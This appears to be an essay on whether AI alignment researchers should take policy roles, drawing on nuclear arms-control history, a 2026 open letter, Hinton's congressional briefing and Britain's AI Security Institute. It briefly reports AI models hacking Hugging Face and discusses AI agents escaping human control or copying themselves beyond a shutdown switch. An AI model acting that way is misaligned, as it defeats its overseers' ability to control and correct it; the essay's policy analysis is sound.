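Jasanoff's (2008) review of Pielke's book, *Speaking Honestly to Power*, adds that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choices. Her example is Britain's Warnock report of 1984, which helped establish the rule that researchers may experiment on human embryos only in their first 14 days. The rule gave people who disagreed deeply about embryos a boundary they could accept. Compute thresholds can also provide such a boundary, although nothing special happens to a model at 10^26 operations. Jasanoff wants advisers to act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives and to be open about their uncertainty and the limits of their information.

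Her account of how advice works is convincing, but it doesn't make Pielke's roles useless. A minister still needs to know whether an adviser is answering a question or arguing for a policy, even if the answer involves some value judgement.

*Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes a different criticism. A small group of scientists once had real influence on American policy, but the process has since become far more crowded and the government's own technical staff have grown in number and sophistication, so an individual scientist now struggles to be heard. If that is right, an outside researcher's choice of role matters less than whether someone inside the government passes the advice on, and that person may well be a generalist.

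### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is probably the most ambitious attempt at arbitration in AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, led more than 100 experts in writing the second edition, which came out in February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks, without recommending any particular policy.

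An honest broker would have compared options such as licensing, liability and a ban, with the likely consequences of each. Bengio and his colleagues left most of that to governments, so they were closer to arbiters. They still had to decide which risks to cover and how much evidence to require before mentioning one, and Jasanoff would count both as partly political decisions. Pielke accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does a similar job for climate science, of stealth advocacy.

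Pielke thinks it is very hard for one person to be an arbiter or an honest broker, because experts disagree about what the science shows and everyone has biases. Working in a large group gives some protection against these problems. Bengio signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and a government that disliked his politics would have less reason to trust a summary he had written alone than one written with a large group.

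Alignment researchers are well suited to writing the parts of such a report that cover deception or how tests mislead, and they can do this in a few weeks without changing jobs. Organising the work of 100 experts and keeping 30 governments interested takes much longer, and a good generalist would probably do it better.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on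 US govt* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter resembles honest brokering in one way, because its signatories say the world may need "the option to buy time" and want governments to create that option. But it is advocacy, because they ask for one thing without comparing it with the alternatives. They advocate openly, since anyone can see where they work.

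The open letter from frontier lab employees says little about machine learning, and writing it mainly took skill with wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that its drafters wrote of "pacing" AI rather than pausing it, asked for preparation rather than a slowdown now, and did not spell out the existential risks. People who disagreed about the danger could therefore all sign. Fortune (2026) called the same language careful and slightly vague. The wording that made so many signatures possible also produced a request that commits the government to very little.

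The letter carried weight because of who signed it and what they presumably see at work. A generalist could have drafted it, perhaps better than most researchers, but even a thousand generalists' signatures would not have had the same effect. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Signing takes a few minutes, so researchers who do it lose almost no time for alignment research. A researcher who leaves a developer to become a full-time advocate stops doing that research altogether and slowly loses the inside knowledge that made their signature valuable.

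### Geoffrey Hinton's briefing

Geoffrey Hinton's role in Congress on 16 September 2026 is harder to classify. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Sanders invited him to brief members of Congress behind closed doors. In an invitation to the briefing obtained by Curi (2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*), Sanders promised "some of the leading experts in the world" on the Hugging Face incident and the dangers of AI.

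In principle, that is a job for arbiters. One of the speakers, Ajeya Cotra, fitted that role well because she had helped investigate the incident independently. But Sanders was already sponsoring a bill to pause AI development. Another speaker, the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the conference where Sanders and Bannon spoke the day before. KNBA's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes the institute as an advocacy group.

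Nobody can check what Hinton told the members of Congress. HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that a briefing, unlike a hearing, produces no transcript or sworn testimony. Afterwards he told reporters that Congress had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, and that "We need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He also said that AI was now designing better AI, which other researchers can at least partly test. The deadline is a forecast combined with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the call to slow down is a recommendation.

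Hinton made the recommendation openly, so he was not a stealth advocate in the usual sense. But a listener who respects his knowledge of neural networks might give the same weight to his view of how long Congress has to act. His comparisons show how loose such judgements can be. In September he called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl". By November he was comparing the summer's incidents to the much milder Three Mile Island accident and saying that AI's Chernobyl might come that year or the next, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026).

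Sanders invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reported that the only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Other Republicans may have stayed away because the invitation came from Sanders, or they might not have come to hear Hinton whoever had invited him. Kennedy said afterwards that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be serious. He had also tried to fast-track a bill meant to stop AI agents escaping human control, but Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. More technical advice would probably not have stopped Paul from doing so.

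### What each role takes besides machine learning

A pure scientist needs only research skills and can stay in their current job. Their papers can still affect policy. For example, the head of CeSIA shows politicians a paper on agentic misalignment.

Scientists in the other roles must deal with people who want an answer. In September, members of Congress crowded into a meeting that Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, had planned with one of them. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an interview in which Soares recalled that they asked him "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?"

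An arbiter could handle the first question. They would have to restate it as something researchers can estimate, such as when AI might do most AI research without help, then give the range of expert opinion and explain why it is so wide. Someone who knows the research will do this better than a generalist, but they also need the restraint not to recommend a policy when a worried politician asks for one.

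The second question calls for an advocate or an honest broker, and ML knowledge is only a small part of the answer. Congress already had many options. *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, in The Straits Times, describes a House bill that would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems. Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna proposed certifying new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. An honest broker would have to explain what each option would cost, who would enforce it, how courts might treat it and whether it could pass. An experienced legislative aide could do most of that, and ask an ML researcher whether a shutdown switch would work on a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

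In advocacy, generalists are usually as good as researchers, or better, at the daily work of meetings, drafting and bargaining. Researchers have the advantage of authority, which is greatest for the few who are famous, like Geoffrey Hinton, or have recently worked at a leading developer, and much smaller for a typical alignment researcher in their twenties.

### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

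A legislator who can't check a technical claim has to ask whether the person making it has a reason to slant it, and taking a side gives them one. According to the Ecological Society of America, Pielke argues that scientists jeopardise their credibility when they present a political preference as the only scientific option. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* accepts that political visibility can undermine a scientist's authority, but asks whether scientists who believe society is in danger have a duty to speak anyway. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb believed they had that duty.

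Experimental evidence suggests that scientists often lose little credibility when they advocate for policies. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Each person saw one of six versions, chosen at random, which ranged from reporting a finding to endorsing a specific policy. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of them, including one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

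Taking sides in party politics appears to do more harm. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Floyd Zhang reported an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles about Covid-19 vaccines, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed their views.

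Neither experiment involved AI or legislators, who may remember for years which side an adviser took. If the results apply here, an alignment researcher can probably argue for mandatory audits without losing much trust, but should be careful about doing so while siding with one party. Hinton was less careful in the November interview, where, according to 444, he predicted that a worldwide blackout or payments failure caused by AI would finally bring the world's leaders to their senses, "except Trump".

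Staying out of advocacy doesn't guarantee trust either. In September, David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman to "Stop pretending METR is independent", because he considered the evaluator too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) printed the post and agreed with his suspicion that the companies wanted to capture their regulators. METR's work is mostly arbitration, so the complaint was about whom its staff know rather than what they recommend. Some technical people have also lost government appointments because of their perceived allegiances. Many alignment researchers have worked at the leading developers or have friends there, so a critic like Sacks might find a security engineer without those ties more believable, even if the engineer knew less about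 the model.

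## The atomic scientists in nuclear arms control

Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb spent much of the next 30 years advising presidents, lobbying Congress and negotiating with Soviet scientists. They are the best-documented case of technologists entering policy, and some writers on AI treat them as a model. Their knowledge of physics mattered a great deal in some episodes and very little in others.

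### Chicago, summer 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago addressed *The Franck Report* to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They urged him to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan. They argued that the bomb could not stay an American secret for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the facts behind it, and that an arms race was certain without international control. They also argued that the United States would be badly placed in such a race because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities.

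The prediction about secrecy depended on physics, and it was a good one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. It tested one in 1949, with some help from spies. The scientists also knew that a government would have to control fissionable material. CERN Courier describes them explaining to policymakers that many countries could make a bomb if they had the material, so it mattered more than the secrets.

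No one could work out from physics whether a demonstration of the bomb would make Japan surrender. The government's own scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, knew at least as much physics as James Franck's committee and disagreed with its report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Franck took the report to Washington, but one of Stimson's aides lied to keep him from seeing the secretary, the Nuclear Museum says. Better contacts might have got Franck a meeting but probably wouldn't have changed the decision, since Stimson and his advisers found the argument unpersuasive, as Arms Control Wonk (2011) notes.

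Leo Szilard, another of the seven, had already given a memorandum to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who refused to show it to President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). In a covering letter, Szilard wrote that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". Making that case required no scientific expertise. The signatories' advantage was that they knew the bomb existed, and they lost it on 6 August, when the world learned about the bomb.

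### Civilian control

That autumn the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers hold the top posts in atomic energy and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it at first, but many younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. In August 1946 Truman instead signed a law that put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners.

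Alice Kimball Smith, who had lived at Los Alamos during the war, wrote the standard history of this campaign, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). She gives the scientists much of the credit for defeating the bill. They had just built the weapon that ended the war, and members of Congress wanted to meet them. They also taught those members some elementary physics. But whether officers or civilians should run an agency is not a scientific question, and two government lawyers, James Newman and Byron Miller, drafted most of the alternative. The scientists also failed to get the open exchange of research they wanted, because the new law had severe secrecy rules too.

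The campaign did little harm to physics. The bomb was finished, many of the campaigners were between wartime work and university posts, and most returned to research within a year or two. William Higinbotham, who led the federation in Washington, had moved to a new laboratory by the end of 1947.

### The plan for international control

Physics had more influence on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Its five main authors were a lawyer, a telephone executive, a chemist, an engineer and Oppenheimer, who taught the others the nuclear physics they needed. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national programmes, because the early steps towards a power station and a bomb are the same. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant under national ownership would then be a violation, so inspectors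 would not have to establish what its owners intended.

A generalist is unlikely to have thought of that plan without a physicist's help. The plan also contained a technical mistake, the suggestion that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it very hard to use in a bomb. Later work showed that this was far too optimistic.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. Levine writes in *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of Robert Gilpin's history of the period, that almost all scientists had agreed on the plan. Their agreement didn't help, because the two governments distrusted each other for reasons that had little to do with physics. Baruch's additions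 probably made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept, but a better negotiator might well have failed too.

### The hydrogen bomb

Scientists soon split. A 1962 Kirkus review of *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes a small group willing to give up almost anything for international control and a larger one that reluctantly accepted that America needed nuclear weapons.

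In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisory committee whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and all eight members present advised against it. One of their technical reasons was that the design then available needed tritium, and making it would reduce the reactors' output of plutonium for fission bombs. But the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Its main objection was that the weapon could become a means of genocide.

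Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, rejecting its moral judgement, which any citizen could have offered. The committee's technical forecast was sound, since Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951 and the United States tested it in 1952.

At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, his opponents used his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb and his old Communist associations against him. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. Its final decision relied on his character and associations, but other advisers could see that giving unwelcome advice had not helped him. The government also lost an adviser whose technical judgement it had relied on for a decade.

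### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests made a test ban popular in the 1950s. The United States would not agree to one without a way to detect cheating, and underground tests were the hardest to detect. How to detect violations was a technical question, and governments on both sides of the Cold War sent scientists to answer it.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how little data those scientists had. In April 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union and mobile inspection teams could together detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The panel had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September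 1957. It had no diplomats or political scientists, but it judged that a ban's political advantages would be large. In a report from that spring, published by the US State Department, a working group also called it undesirable to stop testing before that year's American test series ended.

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said he did not expect them to need political guidance. All three American delegates were physicists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

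The scientists soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and at sea. For underground tests they relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground should first move down. To tell the two apart, the Western scientists wanted a clear first movement at five stations or more. Smaller explosions produce weaker signals, so the number of stations needed depended on the smallest test that governments wanted to identify.

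| Proposal | Stations | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Spacing set by the needs of detecting tests in the air |
| American, by two young physicists | About 650 | Identify 90% of underground events of one kiloton or more |
| British, by William Penney | 160–170, plus ten ships | Identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more |

The conference adopted a system based on Penney's. International teams would have to inspect the sites of events the network could not identify. Estimates of how many such events would exceed five kilotons ranged from 20 to 100 a year.

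In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes the conference from inside American intelligence. He thought the Western scientists had bargained well. They wanted aircraft to collect radioactive dust, while the Soviet scientists, whose government feared spying, insisted that ground stations were enough. The Western side kept to its technical case for weeks, and the Soviet side finally accepted flights over national territory with foreign observers on board. Three Western scientists also did an analysis that no generalist could have done. They worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations of nuclear tests and showed that Soviet estimates of how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion were much too high. The Soviet delegation accepted the correction.

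### How the agreement came apart

Underground tests in the American Hardtack II series in October 1958 gave signals about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from the Rainier data, and the first movement was harder to read. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, government seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". Detecting explosions had become only slightly harder, but it was difficult to tell them from earthquakes.

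Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, presented a theory of how to cheat. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of crushing, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could then go undetected by the network. RAND scientists had developed the theory at the suggestion of Teller, who opposed a test ban. Bethe supported a ban, but he checked the theory, thought it was right and helped to present it to the Soviet delegation. This is good evidence that he was not just arguing for his side.

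The experts met again in late 1959 and agreed on almost nothing. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found from the transcripts that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The Soviet scientists threw out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans kept them. Each side then fitted a formula for the magnitude *M* of a test with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

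American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 20-kiloton test the formulas give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. For a one-kiloton test they give 3.65 and 4.2, and this gap mattered a lot because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as large as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000.

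Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to disagree. The data were so limited that honest scientists could reach the conclusions their governments preferred. Sending better scientists would not have solved this problem, which lasted until more explosions and instruments provided better data, after the negotiations were over.

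### The treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union largely accepted the threshold a month later, but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and rejected the proposed quota of inspections. Both sides misjudged how large a test the threshold would allow. Magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better, so the limit would have constrained Soviet testing much more than American testing.

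By early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on inspections were close. President Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered two or three. American research had already reduced the expected number of unidentified Soviet seismic events above magnitude 4.75 to 10 or 15 a year. But Soviet leaders thought inspectors would spy, and Kennedy probably could not have won the two-thirds Senate vote needed for a complete test ban even if Khrushchev had accepted his number.

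That July, the diplomat Averell Harriman went to Moscow and, in about ten days, settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. The American team had one seismologist, Frank Press. The team tried to arrange for him to meet his Soviet counterparts, but they were said to be unavailable. The treaty had five short articles and no inspection system. It greatly reduced fallout, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

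Richards and Zavales conclude that detection was much better than leading advisers had told Congress. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. The true figure was close to zero. Scientists had been relying on the first movement of the P-wave, which is often lost in background noise. The method that worked compares P-waves with the slower waves that travel along the earth's surface. These surface waves are on average more than six times larger for an earthquake than for an explosion with a P-wave of the same size. Researchers were only beginning to publish this method in 1963. By the late 1960s they could meet the standard the United States had wanted without building the Geneva network.

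The advisers had some reason for caution at the time. When the United States exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres under New Mexico in December 1961, the depth calculated from seismic data was about 130 kilometres. The explosion would have counted as an earthquake under rules the Soviet Union had proposed.

### Were the scientists naive?

Gilpin (1962), in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argued that scientists' technical advice carried political assumptions that they did not always recognise, and that governments needed better ways to fit such advisers into policymaking. His best example is the 1958 Geneva report, which the Americans treated as provisional science. The chief Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated it as binding and would not reopen it when the new data arrived. A diplomat or lawyer would have seen the risk of such a disagreement before anyone signed.

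Reviewers disagreed about how far to trust Gilpin. The physicist Eugene Wigner, in his *Review of "American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy"*, found few errors and none that mattered much, while *Blind to Reality* accused Gilpin of putting his case before his integrity. Gilpin blamed the Soviet side alone for the breakdown of 1959, but Barth's reading of the transcripts doesn't fully support this. Scoville's account of the aircraft dispute shows that scientists could bargain effectively when they held firm on a technical point. The charge of naivety applies more to how Washington organised the conference than to the people who attended.

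The conference also shows how easily governments choose the wrong technical people. Nuclear physicists had the prestige and filled the American delegation, but the main question was about seismology, a field that received about $0.7 million a year from the American government before 1960. The most useful result of the episode may have been a panel's recommendation in 1959 to spend many times that on seismic research. The government did so, and people who had stayed in their own field solved the problem that the negotiators had been unable to solve.

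### Missile defence

Physicists did better in the argument over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to destroy incoming warheads. Scientific advisers inside the government helped stop two systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, though they were not unanimous. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) said it was confined to technical matters, but added that there appeared to be "a need for deployment".

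In a speech in September 1967, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued at length that a defence against Soviet missiles made no sense, then announced a smaller system, Sentinel, against China. President Johnson expected the Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had long advised the government, took the argument to the public in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They explained how an attacker could defeat the system cheaply. The attacker could send decoys, such as light balloons, along with the warheads. In space there is no air to slow them, so a balloon and a warhead travel together and are hard to tell apart on radar. The balloon drops behind when they reach the atmosphere, but by then it is too late for a long-range interceptor. The attacker could also explode a warhead high up, ahead of the others. The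 explosion strips electrons from the air, which blocks radar for a time.

The argument was hard to dismiss because it was specific. Time's *The ABM* reported that when Bethe testified to a Senate subcommittee in early 1969, he called Sentinel's components "well designed" and accepted that short-range interceptors could protect missile silos. He objected to the long-range interceptor. Time also quoted him as saying that he expected China to design its missiles around whatever the Americans built. Working out these points, and knowing which parts of the system to concede, took physicists with access to secret programmes, though a generalist could have repeated the points after a briefing.

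The public turned against Sentinel for a much simpler reason. People who had no opinion about decoys did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a campaigner named Mack, who had colleagues at the University of Washington, wrote to newspapers and city officials around the country to ask where the Army meant to put its missiles. At least seven of the first ten sites were very close to large populations. A congressman from Seattle put the findings in the *Congressional Record*. This research required organisation but no scientific training.

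In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system to protect missile silos, which was much closer to what Bethe had been willing to accept. It survived in the Senate that August by a single vote. The ABM Treaty of 1972 then limited each superpower to two sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

### The economists

Some of the most important ideas behind that treaty came from people who were not scientists. Thomas Schelling was an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan. He and Morton Halperin, a political scientist in his early twenties, published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and that some weapons make such a war more likely by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first.

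An invented example shows why this made missile defence look dangerous even if it worked. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 80. If the other attacks with everything, 920 get through and the defence is nearly useless. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 90% of its enemy's missiles, the enemy has only 100 left to retaliate with, and 20 get through. The defence makes striking first far more attractive, which gives the other country a reason to fire early or build more missiles.

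This argument contains no physics, but physicists are needed to judge whether the defence could stop 80 missiles. The two groups learned from each other, mainly in seminars at Harvard and MIT from about 1960. Schelling acquired enough interactional expertise to discuss weapons with the people who designed them, and many physicists learned to think about stability. Halperin then took the ideas into the Pentagon, where he worked on arms control under McNamara.

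In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler calls this network an epistemic community, a group of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. He argues that American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control, that it spread to the Soviet Union, and that the 1972 treaty embodied it. The change in the Soviet position gives his argument some support. When McNamara warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about missile defences in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

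But Soviet leaders may simply have feared losing a race in ABM technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because its supporters served three purposes at once: disarmament, stability and American advantage. An official who cared nothing for Schelling's theory could still support the treaty because it held back a Soviet programme. Building that kind of coalition is ordinary political work, and neither physicists nor economists are especially good at it.

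### What carries over to AI

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The emergence of cooperation*, compares Adler's experts with today's effective altruists and concludes from his work that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions. Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They think technical experts can be crucial but need political skill, and that support for radical schemes of control can be shallow. Afina and Lewis of the think tank Chatham House disputed a related comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written when AI companies' leaders were calling for an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

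Alignment researchers lack several advantages that the physicists had. After Hiroshima, nobody had to take the physicists' word for what the bomb could do. Alignment researchers mostly warn about systems that do not exist yet, and their audience can reasonably ask how they know. In 1945 the American government also owned every bomb and every plant that made them, so the scientists could change how the country ran atomic energy by winning one vote in Congress. Private companies in several countries build advanced AI, and they employ many of the people best able to advise on controlling it. Inspectors can count bombs and weigh plutonium, but a model's weights are harder to track because anyone who has them can copy them.

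For someone deciding whether to move, the biggest difference is that the physicists had finished building the bomb. They gave up very little by going to Washington in 1945, but would have given up a great deal in 1943. If Garriga-Alonso is right that default training is enough, alignment researchers are now roughly where the physicists were in 1945. If he is wrong, they would be leaving halfway through their work. The comparison is also imperfect because the physicists built the weapon, whereas alignment researchers are trying to make AI safer, so stopping early has different consequences.

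The most effective physicists also kept their jobs. Bethe remained a professor at Cornell and Garwin stayed at IBM while they served on panels, checked other people's claims and testified. This kept their knowledge up to date, which gave officials reason to keep consulting them. An alignment researcher who spends a few weeks a year doing similar work for a government would follow their example more closely than one who resigns to become a policy adviser.

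## Technical staff in government AI institutes

Bethe and Garwin advised the US government while holding jobs elsewhere. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have tried employing AI researchers full-time in government AI institutes. The British institute has grown to about 200 people and outlasted two prime ministers. The American one has had far less money, and two of its heads left within a few months in 2026.

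### Hiring researchers into the civil service

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created AISI, the British institute, in November 2023, months after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast AI was advancing. AISI reported in its *Third progress report* that it had hired 23 researchers in a few months. By 2025 its technical team numbered 100, according to its job advertisement *Research Director*. When it advertised for a new director in June 2026, in *Director AISI*, it had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which probably includes only technical staff. If these round figures are right, the technical team grew very quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards.

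Ordinary civil service recruitment would have made that growth difficult. British departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition. AI researchers are used to faster hiring, often going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service hiring and can legally exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. AISI approached the commission in 2024, arguing that it had to build a team quickly and could not find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government.

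The two bodies then tried out "class approvals", which allow AISI to make a small number of appointments without open competition, within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still have several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports to the commission on how it uses the approvals, and the commission publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts. As AISI's reporting improved, the commission raised the number of exceptions allowed, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

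The commission was describing its own decision when it presented the arrangement as a success, and it gives no figures for how many people AISI hired this way, how long they stayed or how they compared with people hired normally. The arrangement does show that the British government thought technical staff scarce enough to relax its hiring rules for them. However, the commission refers to "highly specialised AI and technical skills", which a security engineer or an ML engineer with no interest in alignment could have.

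### Pay and money

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times. Technical staff receive part of their salary as a "technical talent allowance" on top of the civil service base. The June 2026 advertisement for a director offered between £100,000 and £162,500, so a well-paid researcher could earn more than the director.

Many researchers at AISI turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who was 25 in May 2026, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. He chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for a valuation of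 perhaps $900 billion.

The donations lost through a pay cut can be large. If a researcher turned down $2 million a year for AISI's top technical salary, and would have given half the difference to charity, the lost donations would be about $900,000 a year before tax, enough to pay more than four people at AISI's top salary. The loss to the world is much smaller if the researcher would have kept the money or was choosing between AISI and a university. The pay ceiling also selects for applicants who care a lot about the work or have savings, and their performance may be a poor guide to how a typical alignment researcher would do.

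The New York Times compares the £360 million (about $480 million) of government money behind Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart was due to receive in 2026. The British figure seems to cover several years, because AISI put its own funding at £66 million per financial year. That is about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, or nearly nine times the American budget instead of 48 times. If the American institute paid everyone AISI's top technical salary, $10 million would cover about 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

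### Who has run AISI

The researchers do most of the research, but people from other backgrounds have mostly run the organisation.

| Person | Background | Role at AISI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Alignment research | Research director, then chief scientist | Former chief scientist |
| Jade Leung | AI governance research | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair |
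| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | Interim director | Left AISI in August to return to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Political adviser and entrepreneur | Director | Director |
| Nate Burnikell | Career civil servant | Deputy director of research, then chief strategy officer | Chief strategy officer |

Irving is the clearest case of an alignment researcher who moved into government. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, which according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* covered the safety of large language models and more general future systems. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, and encouraged other technical people to follow him. He started in April 2024. About two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite so far and credited the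 institute with sharpening the discussion of AI risks in the British government, in allied governments and among the public. He was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research non-profit.

Irving helped to lead AISI, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but his career is still informative. He could go straight back to research, presumably because AISI had employed him as a scientist and he had kept up with the field. A less well-known researcher who spent the same two years writing briefings for ministers might have found it harder to return.

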